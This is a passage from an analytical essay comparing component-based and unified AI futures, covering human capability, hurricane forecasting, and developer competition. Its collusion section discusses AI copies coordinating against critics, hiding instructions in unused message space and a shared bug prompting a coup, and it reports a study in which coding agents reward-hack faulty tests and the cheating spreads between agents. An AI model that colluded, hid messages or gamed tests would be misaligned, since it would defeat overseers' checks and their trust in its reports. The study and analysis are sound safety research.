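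Owners want someone or something to be accountable, but this could be a person or an ordinary program. One commenter under *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* proposed giving final authority to code written and checked by people, with the AI model acting only within limits set by that code. For example, a self-driving car could hand control to a simpler system when its main model meets an unfamiliar scene. If the simpler system also fails, a basic controller could apply the brakes.

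Another commenter asked who would decide which jobs these services should do. If an AI system decides, the collection is hard to distinguish from a single governing agent. If the company that made the AI decides, it has to manage thousands of uses. It could hand most of that work to AI, which again results in a governing agent, or leave it to product teams that behave like separate firms. If the wider economy decides, many customers with conflicting goals direct the services. The services seem least likely to share a purpose in this case, although any one customer could still assemble a unified agent.

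### Drexler's reply and its limits

Drexler argues in his 2019 report that collusion depends on conditions developers can control. Similar systems can collude fairly easily if they communicate freely and have information about each other's circumstances. Collusion is much harder for systems with different designs, different jobs and little communication. In his open agency, a model that hid a harmful step in its proposed plan would succeed only if the critics overlooked it, and critics whose job is to find faults have no incentive to do so. If each task is bounded, the proposing model also can't offer them anything later in return.

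Drexler also separates broad knowledge from broad goals. An AI critic can know a great deal about the world and still aim only to find errors in one document. One commenter under *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* cited the report's section on this and suspected that people were merging the two ideas under the phrase "narrow AI".

The reply is weaker if every role uses the same model, because copies tend to make the same mistakes. If three critics each miss one harmful plan in ten, all three would miss the same plan one time in 1,000 if their mistakes were independent, but one time in ten if they missed exactly the same plans. Another commenter made this point about armed forces. A military could survive the failure of one AI system if it had others that failed in different ways, but the market's tendency towards a few base models makes such variety harder to get. In the commenter's example,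 a bug leads the AI to stage a coup. Copies could do this without coordinating beforehand, because the same bug could affect them all.

Commenters also suggested that developers could defend against this by erasing an agent's working memory after each small task, leaving no spare room in messages for hidden instructions, and having a model from a different company check the work. One commenter pointed out several weaknesses in this approach. Models increasingly train on text that other models wrote, so they could pick up a common code. Message formats tend to grow and acquire unused space. Agents that can browse the web could also find information that other agents left there. Erasing memory also makes work like Ngo's essay harder, because the writer needs to keep the whole argument in mind.

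Even a perfect open agency would probably count as a group agent, because it represents the situation, works towards a goal and corrects its course when a plan fails. At best, Drexler's defences stop the parts from uniting around a goal that nobody gave them. They don't stop the parts from acting together, and users would not want them to.

### How cheating spreads from agent to agent

Behavior can also spread through a group that has no common plan. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this with programming problems that each included a test that only a wrong answer could pass. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail that test, or stop and report the fault. An agent cheated if it wrote code to give the wrong answer, which its instructions forbade. This is a form of reward hacking, or getting a passing score by exploiting flaws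 in the grading.

The work consisted of 17 experiments on six commercial models, with 20,111 agents in total (agents that worked for several rounds count once per round). Vaid preregistered each experiment, fixing the design and analysis in writing beforehand. Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna.

Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams that could read a record of each other's submissions, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. Even with no teammates and an empty record, 30 of 68 agents cheated after reading one sentence saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests.

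Every OpenAI model tested and two small open models cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it saw an accepted cheat. This may not hold for other Claude models or other settings. In an experiment by Hu and colleagues (2026), which Vaid also cites, Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

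To study larger groups, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the code that six neighbours had submitted in the previous round, without labels. One planted agent always cheated, and 64 others always submitted correct code. The share of the remaining agents who cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Overall, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

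That comparison alone can't show how much of the difference came from influence, since cheaters could also cluster because some problems were easier to cheat on. The team experiments are stronger evidence of cause and effect, because Vaid controlled which record each agent saw.

### Shared conduct without a shared goal

The agents in these experiments had little to cooperate on. Each worked in a private copy of the task and made its own submission, so one agent's cheating could help another pass only by showing it how. Vaid's two explanations are that an accepted cheat signals that cheating is allowed and that it shows other agents a method that works. Neither explanation requires the agents to want the same outcome for the group.

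One experiment comes close to directly testing Drexler's reply. Vaid had a copy of gpt-5.6-luna review submissions written by other copies, and it approved only 1 of 172 cheats. If the copies had shared the goal of getting cheats accepted, the reviewer should have let far more through. Giving one copy a different role was enough to make it reject what another had done. But the review did not stop cheating from spreading. Of the 172 workers who then saw a cheat in the record, 59 went on to cheat themselves, even though the reviewer had rejected nearly all of those cheats.

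When the cheater recommended the cheat in the team chat, 53 of 84 agents cheated, compared with 54 of 84 without the message, so the recommendation had no visible effect. A warning from an honest agent reduced the number to 18. In another experiment, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning if the record had marked the cheat as accepted, compared with 20% if the cheat had no label.

A lasting goal should also carry over to new work. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a second problem, compared with 32% of those that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem. The habit of cheating seems to have depended mostly on what remained in the agent's context, so it might last longer in fleets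 with a detailed shared memory. Vaid leaves open whether a record of an accepted cheat in such a memory, or in training data, would cause lasting misbehaviour.

Systems that behave alike can still do serious damage. A commenter under *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* imagined many traders using versions of one model. Because they would all react in the same predictable way, someone could manipulate them with false news. If they all sold at once, it might look like a conspiracy, even though each would be trying to make money at the others' expense.

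To find out whether a group shares a goal, researchers would need tasks in which the agents' results affect each other. They could let an agent sacrifice its own score to raise the team's, without telling it to, and see whether it does. They could also remove one agent halfway through and see whether the others take over its part of a plan that nobody had assigned them.

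## What each forecast implies for human capability

AI can make people more capable in at least three ways. Suppose a shopkeeper who knows no Portuguese starts selling to customers in Brazil. A translation model lets her write to them at once, which raises her assisted ability, meaning what she can do while using AI. If she also picks up some Portuguese, she raises her unaided ability, which she keeps even if she stops using the model. If she instead has an agent handle all the Brazilian orders, the shop would sell more, although she would do little of the work and learn nothing from it. This would raise collective output, the total that people get done when AI does some or all of the work.

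Under the component forecast, the main gain is in assisted ability, because people would pick parts and combine them for their own purposes. The unified forecast mainly implies greater collective output, since a system that does whole tasks needs little from people beyond a request. Neither forecast implies greater unaided ability.

### The argument from shared parts to human gains

People who expect components to make humans more capable usually have something like this in mind:

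1. People can select and combine the parts.
2. A person with the parts achieves nearly as much as an agent with the same parts.
3. So human capability rises along with AI capability.

The claim that human capability "rises along with" AI could mean that people do better than they would without AI, or that they keep up with AI. The first requires only that the components be useful. The second also requires that a person using them can nearly match a unified agent, and most of the dispute is about whether that is true.

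Katja Grace defended this premise in AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), in reply to the claim that superhuman AI could overpower humanity. She argued that people often compare advanced AI with humans who lack the latest AI tools. An AI agent that made art would have been much faster than an artist of 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than an artist of late 2022, who could use image generators. If people always have tool versions of the latest abilities, agents may never have an overwhelming lead on important tasks. Even if agents were still better than people, she argued, a smaller lead would put less pressure on everyone to hand power to AI, which would make any loss of human control slower and easier to prevent.

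Grace listed three advantages that agents might keep. Some abilities may have no tool version, for instance if training a capable system always produces an agent. An agent also has access to the final goal at every step, while a tool that does one part of a job doesn't. Ngo's separate essay-writing services would each lack the whole argument in the same way. Finally, an agent can use its own abilities more smoothly than a person can use a tool. Someone who multiplies quickly in their head, for example, will do it more often than someone who has to find a calculator.

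She thought this last advantage mattered mostly for brief, unimportant tasks. Mental arithmetic might help people buy cheaper groceries, but it wouldn't help much with a large financial decision, because fetching a calculator takes almost no time compared with making the decision. This seems right for a task with one big calculation, but many large tasks consist of thousands of small steps. A programmer who loses ten seconds each time she passes something to or from a tool will lose more than five and a half hours over 2,000 exchanges. The programmer can avoid this by handing over longer stretches of the work, but then the tool is doing what an agent does.

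Grace also suggested that, if she was right, agents might have a large advantage in fast-moving situations, while tools might do most of the large, one-off work, such as advanced science. Mathematics has not followed that pattern so far, since OpenAI used 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem.

Her argument also has support that doesn't depend on speed or skill. Employers don't understand AI systems well enough to be sure how they will behave, so an agent that is only slightly better than a person with tools may not be worth the risk. This reason to keep people involved gets weaker as the agent's advantage grows.

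### Advice that people follow like a map

A person who works with a very capable system may slow the work down or introduce mistakes. Ngo expected efficiency to push people out of even top jobs. A commenter on his critique of Drexler disagreed, expecting people to stay involved in nearly all important decisions at least until AI had helped with problems like curing cancer and ending global poverty. The commenter predicted that chief executives would have AI advisers that did most of the thinking, and would use them the way the commenter used Google Maps, almost always following the directions but checking for things like a closed road. Such checks need not slow a company down much.

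Ngo replied that this kind of involvement was irrelevant, because the AI would in effect be acting on its own while a person stood ready to stop it. He compared the AI's role to that of today's chief executive and the human's to that of today's board of directors. He added that nearly all of a chief executive's work is thinking, so giving the advice is about as hard as doing the job. The commenter answered that people do have significant control over chief executives.

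They were arguing about control, and the commenter has a point there, since a board that can dismiss the chief executive has some power. But that power doesn't enable the board to run the company as well as the executive does.

The comparison with a map also makes checking look easier than it usually is. A driver can see that a road is closed without knowing how to plan a route, and the map may not have this information yet. A chief executive reading an AI system's plan for a merger has no such obvious sign that something is wrong. If finding the flaw takes as much understanding as writing the plan, a person without that understanding can only approve or reject it blindly. So a person probably adds most to a capable system when they have information it lacks, and when they can check its work with much less effort than it took to produce.

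### How hurricane forecasters use AI models

The US National Hurricane Center is a good case to examine because it compares every forecast with what the storm did. Every six hours, its specialists publish an official forecast of a storm's track (where it will go) and intensity (how strong its winds will be), up to five days ahead. They draw on many separately made models. Some solve the equations of the atmosphere on supercomputers, and others rely on statistics from past storms. The specialists also use consensus aids, which are programs that combine the results of several models. One of these, HCCA, weights each model by its past performance and corrects for that model's usual errors.

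These forecasters therefore worked much as the component forecast describes even before they had AI models. According to eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), the forecasters began using AI models in late June 2025, and in 2026 the center added Google DeepMind's model to some of its consensus aids.

Google DeepMind's storm model is a reusable component, but its design fits the forecast that AI will consolidate into unified agents. Forecasters used to need two kinds of model, because large air currents steer a storm while much finer processes around its core determine its strength. *WeatherNext* (2026) describes a single model that predicts both a storm's path and its strength. The company trained it end to end on nearly 20 terabytes of global weather data and records of almost 5,000 storms. On average, its three-day forecasts are as good as earlier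 models' two-day forecasts.

In 2025 the official forecasts held up well against it. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, found that the specialists' Atlantic track forecasts were more accurate than those of every other model they compared, but that DeepMind's was slightly better from 12 to 72 hours ahead. In the eastern Pacific, the specialists set records for accuracy, and DeepMind's model still beat them from 48 to 120 hours ahead. On intensity in the Atlantic, the two were about equal, and the specialists were ahead at 12 and 96 hours. (These comparisons leave out the first few storms of the season, when the model wasn't yet available.)

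The model's lead grew in 2026. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports that through September 6, across the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific, the model beat the official track forecasts by as much as 30% at five days. On intensity, it only kept pace with the specialists, and HCCA, a program that blends many models, did best. The official forecasters could consult both the jointly trained model and HCCA, but they led on neither track nor intensity.

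This is fairly strong evidence against the premise that a person using AI components can nearly match AI working alone, at least for long-range forecasts of a storm's track. Forecasters would have come close to DeepMind's accuracy by copying its track, so their own adjustments made the average five-day forecast worse.

But the specialists want their forecasts to be steady as well as accurate, and the center knowingly gives up some accuracy to keep them steady. Models can change their predictions sharply from one run to the next, and a mayor can't order an evacuation, cancel it six hours later and then order it again. When Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's model had by far the lowest track errors overall, but its predictions kept shifting. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the center, thought the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner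 and more consistently. Steadiness alone may not keep people in the job, though, because a program could also steady its forecasts by averaging its last few runs.

Live observation is probably a better reason. Dan Brown, the center's operations chief, told AFP that an algorithm doesn't use live aircraft and satellite data to work out a storm's current structure. Having those data helps forecasters predict rapid intensification, when a storm's winds strengthen by at least 30 knots in a day. Cangialosi and colleagues found that, between 2023 and 2025, the official forecasts caught more of these episodes than the models available in real time did. DeepMind's system was the best at predicting them two to three days ahead in 2025, but it struggled at shorter range, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026). So the specialists seem to contribute most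 in the last hours, when they can use observations that the model can't.

The combination can work very well. Four days before Hurricane Melissa struck Jamaica in October 2025, the official forecast put it over the west of the island with a track error of only 11 nautical miles, according to NOAA, the center's parent agency. DeepMind's model was as good as the official forecast or slightly better over the storm as a whole. It also helped the specialists predict how fast Melissa would strengthen, so the center could warn people early. Those people gained from AI without using it or learning any meteorology, so collective output improved as well as the forecasters' assisted ability.

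### Experiments on people working with AI

Hundreds of experiments have compared people who use AI with people who don't, and some of them also tested the AI system alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. To compare tests with different scoring, they used Hedges' g, which is roughly:

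g = (average score of one group − average score of the other) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread. If people alone average 60 on a test with a standard deviation of 10, and people with AI average 65, g is 0.5.

People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (g = −0.23). The result depended heavily on which was better. When people were better than the AI system, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI system was better, adding a person made the results worse than using the system alone (g = −0.54).

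One set of experiments illustrates this well, because it used the same interface, the same pool of participants and equally accurate AI predictions for each task. In almost all the research that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, the person saw the AI system's suggestion and then made the final choice. In that arrangement, accuracy depends on what people change:

accuracy together = AI's accuracy + errors that people fix − correct answers that people spoil

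Each term is a share of all the cases. Applying this to two of the tasks gives:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI | Net effect of people's changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% | −4 points |
| Identifying birds in pictures | 73% | 81% | 90% | +17 points |

People were little better than chance at spotting fake reviews, and when they overruled the AI system they introduced more errors than they corrected. They knew more about birds, so they could probably tell when to trust the system.

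Most of those experiments predate today's language models. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents for nearly all the searching, reading and calculation. Their October 2026 run covers 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, and the search included research on software engineering, medicine, education and creative work. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 70% of people without it. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI system alone, people with AI again did worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.35).

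These results support the claim that AI raises assisted ability but count against the claim that people keep up. In both reviews, people improved more on their unaided performance when the AI system was stronger than they were. In the 2024 review, those were also the cases where the person and the system together did worse than the system alone. This suggests that as AI improves, people may become steadily more capable than they used to be while contributing less and less to the result. The average gain was no larger with generative AI than with the older systems, but the tasks and participants differed too much for this to be strong evidence.

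In the 2026 analysis, combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of the task. This resembles the component forecast, in which people assign each job to whatever does it best. However, this finding is only a correlation, and other features of those experiments could explain it. In the 2024 analysis, only three of the experiments had assigned subtasks in advance, and their average gain was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

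The pooled figures have other weaknesses. Results varied enormously between experiments, and the researchers checked only 30 papers themselves at each stage of the automated process. The 2024 review also left out any task that a person or an AI system could not attempt alone, including tasks that neither could do, where a person might gain most from AI.

### What people can do without AI afterwards

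To measure unaided ability, researchers have to take the AI away and test people again. Most of this research is on students. A Stanford review by Walker, Fesler and colleagues, updated in November 2026, found strong causal evidence in 52 of 1,686 papers. Being this selective seems wise, since *The Research on AI in Education Is a Mess* (Sawchuk, 2026) reports that a separate review found fatal flaws in recent meta-analyses that rate AI in education highly.

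Students tended to learn less when AI did the work for them. In one experiment, Brazilian undergraduates finished a presentation faster with AI but did worse on a surprise test of the concepts. In another, Canadian beginners who had AI write complete programs did well on the task but understood little of the code. American college students who mostly used AI to draft essays wrote better ones with it, but lost that advantage when they later wrote an essay without it.

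A study of an online mathematics platform found the same pattern outside the laboratory. After ChatGPT came out, students spent less time on practice problems they could paste into a chatbot than on problems with graphs, which were harder to enter. On supervised tests, they then did worse on the kind of problem they could paste during practice.

The results were better, though still mixed, when students used AI to explain material or guide their practice. Two studies found that American college students who used ordinary chatbots to learn an unfamiliar subject scored higher on later tests without AI. Earlier studies of Turkish high school students and American undergraduates had found the opposite. Walker and colleagues suggest that the results may differ because of how the students used the chatbots, but the evidence doesn't establish this. Some gains lasted three days to a week, but nobody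 has yet shown that they last much longer.

Students' own impressions are a poor guide to how much they learn with AI. In several studies, they liked working with it or found the work easier, but learned no more than other students.

The choice between components and unified systems doesn't appear to determine what happens to human capability. The same general chatbot can explain a proof to one student and write it out for another, and Walker and colleagues found that specialised educational tools did not always do better than general chatbots. A unified agent that finishes whole jobs may make it more tempting to skip practice, but a well-chosen set of components would do the same.

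Unaided ability also affects how much people can contribute when they use AI. The participants who identified birds improved on the AI system because they already knew something about birds. If doctors or programmers stop practising the skills that AI takes over, they may end up like the people judging hotel reviews, who made the system's answers worse by overruling it. Because its output could keep rising, a company wouldn't notice the loss until it needed someone to catch the system's mistakes or its supplier withdrew the service.

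### When a plain request is worth more than good parts

The argument from components to human gains also assumes that people can select and combine the parts. Many people can't, or don't have time to. Suppose someone can do 30% of the tasks in some area alone. With the right parts, correctly combined, they could do 80%, but a bad combination doesn't help at all. A general agent that takes requests in plain language does 65%. If p is the chance that the person combines the parts correctly, the parts are the better choice only when:

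0.30 + 0.50p > 0.65

The person therefore has to combine the parts correctly more than 70% of the time. A professional might manage this easily and a beginner might not, so the same parts could give the professional more capability than the agent would, and the beginner less.

Walker and colleagues describe a study in which students who were better at writing prompts and at filtering and checking the results learned the most from an AI tool. In teaching, specific suggestions during a lesson helped less experienced tutors the most, but a broader chatbot for planning and teaching lowered the achievement of students whose teachers were already performing poorly. Walker and colleagues think one reason may be the expertise teachers needed to judge and adapt the chatbot's answers. That chatbot also accepted plain requests, so making a tool easy to ask doesn't remove the need for skill if the user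 still has to judge the answer.

DeepMind's weather model is a shared component that helps organisations with the data and expertise to use it. In August 2026 the company released its code and weights, along with a small version that runs on a single chip in a free online notebook. A national weather service without a supercomputer can now produce its own cyclone forecasts. It still needs a detailed starting snapshot of the atmosphere, which usually comes from a large physics-based system, and people who can recognise a bad run. Most people in the path of a storm would get nothing from the weights, because they need a person or an agent to tell them whether to leave.

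An agent could also combine the components. The sales manager who asked for a client briefing never chose a skill or a calendar server, because the assistant did that. This fits the component forecast, but it changes the kind of gain people get. If the agent picks the parts, the manager's experience is much the same as with a unified system. She makes the request, answers a few questions and decides whether the result is good enough.

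Some people contribute a great deal in this way, like the researcher who directed dozens of agents in checking Fermat's Last Theorem. Not everyone could do this with the same agents, because choosing the right definitions and noticing when the work has gone wrong also take expertise. For an ordinary task whose result the user can easily judge, such as a booking or a translated letter, a unified agent seems likely to help more people than a collection of parts.

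### Implementation capacity

Drexler's hopes for human capability are mostly about collective output. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he argues that AI will expand implementation capacity, the ability to design complex systems, put them into large-scale use, and keep adapting them. AI can speed up each stage, and faster feedback from systems in use improves the next design. A country with more implementation capacity could build power stations or develop vaccines faster, even if no individual engineer had become more skilled.

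People and their organisations are often the bottlenecks. Drexler expects AI to get around many of these bottlenecks by splitting jobs into parts that suit AI, replacing whole processes, or bypassing slow organisations. Implementation capacity could therefore grow while many people have a smaller part in the work.

People can still gain a lot from work they had little part in. Grace compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age who struggles all day to get a pot of water, with Bob, an average person today who can order drinks from across the world. Bob is more powerful because he can draw on what millions of other people discovered, built and organised. Similarly, an AI system's discoveries could make ordinary people much better off even if none of them could have made or followed those discoveries. Grace expected moderately superhuman systems to add to what people can draw on in this way, because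 their owners would sell the systems' work to the rest of the economy. How much everyone else gains would then depend on prices and ownership, which neither forecast settles.

In Drexler's open agency, people keep the important job of choosing among the plans that AI systems propose. Experiments give some reason to worry about this arrangement. In a 2024 review, Vaccaro and colleagues found that people working with AI did worse on decision tasks, which involve choosing from a fixed set of options, than the people or the AI alone, whichever did better.

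Many real choices, unlike the tasks in those experiments, have no correct answer. Whether to protect a coastal town with a sea wall or move its residents inland depends partly on how high the water will rise, and an AI system may soon predict that better than any engineer who might overrule it. The choice also depends on how much the residents would pay, and what risks they would accept, to stay where they are. A person who leaves the prediction to the system keeps authority over how to weigh these preferences, provided they can tell which parts of the plan they are given are predictions and which are judgments about what the residents value.

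## Whether shared components narrow the gap between leading systems

A component that anyone can use might narrow the gap between AI developers, because it gives weaker developers something they couldn't have made themselves. But leading developers can use it too, and they may get more out of it.

The component could also affect two separate gaps, one among the top developers and one between them and their followers. The top developers, mainly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, compete closely and keep the weights of their best models private. The followers include Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek, Chinese companies that release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A good open-weight model may help a start-up a great deal without helping Google at all.

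### Four ways a shared part can change a gap

Suppose a leader's system succeeds at 60% of some set of tasks and a rival's succeeds at 40%, and both adopt the same component. What happens to the gap depends on what the component does:

| Effect of the component | Leader | Rival | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| Adds 10 points to each | 70 | 50 | 20 |
| Multiplies each score by 1.3 | 78 | 52 | 26 |
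| Fixes half of each system's failures | 80 | 70 | 10 |
| Lifts anyone below 55 to 55 | 60 | 55 | 5 |

If b(s) is the benefit to a system that starts at score s, then:

new gap = 20 + b(60) − b(40)

So sharing narrows the gap only if the rival gains more than the leader does.

Among shared components, a source of information that neither system had, such as a company's calendar, comes closest to improving both systems by the same amount. If 10% of tasks only require looking up a meeting, both systems can now do them, however good they are at everything else.

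Skills can widen the gap between two models even when they multiply both pass rates by similar amounts. In the SkillsBench tests by Li and colleagues, skills multiplied GLM 5.1's pass rate by about 1.8 and the weaker MiniMax M2.7's by about 1.9, but GLM's lead in percentage points still grew because it started from a higher rate. However, the strongest group of models gained less than the middle group, so skills narrowed the gap between those two groups, while the weakest group fell further behind the middle.

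Proof checkers and software tests can help AI systems fix some of their mistakes. A weaker system makes more mistakes for these tools to catch, but the gap narrows only if it can also correct the work they reject. If it can't, the tools may help the leading system more.

An openly released model sets a minimum level of performance for companies that can use it. If the open model scores 55, a company whose own model scores 40 can switch to it, while a leader whose model is already better gains nothing. This minimum also rises over time. According to *Open-weight models* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card were matching the best AI systems within a year as of August 2025.

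Sharing can also be one-sided. If the rival discovers a method worth 5 points and keeps it secret, its score rises from 40 to 45 and the gap falls from 20 to 15. If it publishes the method and the leader also gains 5 points, the gap stays at 20. A leader could benefit from openness indefinitely by reading everything its followers publish while publishing nothing itself.

Percentage scores can also make systems look closer than they are. If a shared component raised both systems to about 98%, the gap on these tasks would nearly vanish, but the leader might still be far better at harder ones.

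### Hanson's case that rivals stay close

Hanson expected rivals to stay close because innovation usually comes in many small advances. In AI Impacts' 2019 *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he said the key question was how "lumpy" AI progress would be, meaning how much of it would come from a few large advances instead. When advances are small, no single discovery puts its owner far ahead, and rivals can copy it or make discoveries of their own. One project can leap ahead of everyone only if it makes a very large advance and keeps it private.

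Hanson's evidence came mostly from outside AI. The speed and energy efficiency of the best locomotives have improved fairly smoothly since about 1800, and the biggest jumps account for a small fraction of the total improvement. Similarly, the most-cited research papers receive a relatively small share of all citations, and this pattern is the same in every field. Hanson added that a big idea usually needs many small ones before it works, which smooths out its effect.

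The citation evidence seems the weakest part of this argument. If researchers in every field cite in similar ways, citation counts would look alike even in a field where one discovery mattered more than all the others. Hanson allowed that fields might differ in some deeper sense that citations don't capture. Small advances can also combine into a large jump. The first atomic bomb depended on many separate improvements, and a rival that lacked one essential improvement would have had no bomb.

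Hanson accepted that AlphaGo, the Go program that preceded AlphaGo Zero, was a lump, but he thought it was no larger than others in the previous 70 years of computing. In the same interview he put human-level AI at least a century away, which now looks far too slow. But fast progress need not be lumpy. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score on it has risen very fast but fairly steadily since September 2024, by about 14 points a year.

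In his 2011 debate with Yudkowsky, Robin Hanson argued from history that the societies that first took up farming and industry gained only modestly from being early, because others could copy them and trade with them. Yudkowsky replied by comparing AI projects to species. He argued that farmers and factory owners could learn from each other because they all had human brains. If AI projects can't share what their systems learn, he thought the better precedent was the arrival of humans, who left other species far behind.

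AI developers do copy each other's methods, which favours Hanson's precedent so far. But copying takes time, and the delay matters as much as the size of the advances. If one developer makes every discovery and a rival copies each one after a fixed delay, then:

average lead = rate of progress × copying delay

With progress of 14 points a year and a delay of four months, the lead averages about 4.7 points. If progress comes in tiny steps, the lead stays close to 4.7 all year. If it comes in a single annual jump, the lead is 14 points for four months and zero for the other eight. Less frequent, larger jumps therefore raise the peak lead without changing the average. Yudkowsky worried about what a project could do when its lead was largest. If it could use those four months to make its next advance sooner, its rivals might never catch up.

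*How lumpy AI services?* (Hanson, 2019) opens with Marx and Engels's forecast that each industry would end up under one main monopolist. Many industries still have several large competitors, but this is only weak evidence about AI, because the leader's product could help design its successor.

### Why a lead can last

Anyone can copy an open-weight model for almost nothing, but running it requires buying or renting chips. According to Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang*, Nvidia's chips and the export controls on them give the United States around a tenfold advantage over China in computing power, which translates into a lead of about seven months. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that money had never been a problem for his company, but chip bans were.

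A lead of seven months seems small for ten times the computing power. Estimates of training compute from Epoch AI also suggest that followers can do a lot with less:

| Model | Released | Training compute (operations) | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146.5 |
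| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148.2 |

Kimi K2.5 came within 2 points of GPT-5 less than six months later, with about one-eleventh of the compute. Grok 4 used more than seven times as much compute as GPT-5 and scored lower. The compute figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 are speculative, but an error of a factor of two or three would not change the conclusion that more compute gives a developer a lead only if it uses that compute about as well as its rivals do. Followers may also need far fewer resources to reach a level that someone else has reached than to go beyond it.

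Private data is another advantage that shared software doesn't remove. A developer with millions of users can see which requests its agents fail at and train on similar ones. Developers that are behind could respond by pooling their data. The Danish project that adopted FlexOlmo's design hopes to do this with text its members can't share. But an organisation with valuable records could also sell the leading developer access to them.

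Some models are available only to their developers, so published comparisons mostly measure the gap between released products. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* notes, for example, that outsiders could not independently evaluate Claude Mythos 5 because Anthropic did not release it to the public. If a developer keeps a model private for three months, a follower that matches it four months after release is seven months behind. While the model is private, its developer can use it to help build the next one, and nobody else can train on its outputs.

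Components that suit one model better than others can either narrow or widen the gap. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, quotes advice that prompts and skills written for earlier models are often too prescriptive for Fable 5, and that users should consider removing them. If a public collection of skills still helps weaker models but no longer helps the best one, it narrows the gap. A harness that a developer builds around its own model widens the gap. GPT-6.2 Astra scored much higher on ARC-AGI-3 in a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, which shows how large that effect can be.

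### How close the top developers are

The leader on Epoch's index changed repeatedly in 2026. ProPakistani reported in June that Claude Fable 5 had overtaken GPT-5.5 Pro by one point. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra later took the lead, and Lee gave it a score of 166 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. By November Epoch listed it at 169, presumably because further results had changed the estimate. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 then set a record of 174, according to Epoch's brief of November 11.

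| Time in 2026 | Highest score | Best score from another developer | Lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | GPT-5.5 Pro, 159 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 157 | about 3 |
| June | Claude Fable 5, 161 | GPT-5.5 Pro, 160 | 1 |
| Between June and November | GPT-6 Astra, 166 | Claude Fable 5.1, 164 | 2 |
| Early November | Claude Fable 5.2, 174 | GPT-6 Astra, 169 | 5 |

At 14 points a year, a 5-point lead equals about four months of progress. Fable 5.2's lead lasted only days before OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it. Both companies had been improving their models in private, and one published its results slightly earlier, so OpenAI didn't have to do four months of work in those days. Much of the lead on a public index at any moment may just reflect which company released a model most recently.

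The smallest leads are also statistically weak. In May, Epoch scored GPT-5.5 Pro about 3 points above Claude Opus 4.7, but their uncertainty ranges, 156 to 167 and 153 to 164, mostly overlapped.

Developers can be level overall and still differ in particular subjects. On Epoch's separate scales for each subject, GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering, 164 to 167. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) similarly reports that GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall on its benchmark of 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, law and finance, but did badly at software engineering. A customer who can switch between models might therefore do better than one who relies on a single model.

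Two systems that tie on an index may also both fall short of what people want. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

### How far open-weight models trail

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of three months, or about 7 points. Its most recent estimate for the whole index, from May 2026, is four months and 8 points. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes this as a slight widening, so these estimates don't show open-weight models catching up.

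A lag in months doesn't convert neatly into a gap in points. At 14 points a year, 8 points would take nearly seven months. The lag is the time since a closed model first reached the follower's level, whereas the gap is the distance to the best model now. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives an example from a different index. In June, Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching the closed GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier, but Claude Fable 5 had already reached 60. A follower can match a three-month-old model and still be well behind today's best, especially if the leaders have recently sped up.

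Estimates for particular abilities are mostly longer:

| What was compared | Date | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch's whole index | May 2026 | 4 months |
| Cyber capabilities (UK AI Security Institute) | August 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Reasoning about furniture assembly (Epoch) | September 2026 | about 7 months |
| Cyber capabilities (Epoch) | October 2026 | 6–7 months |

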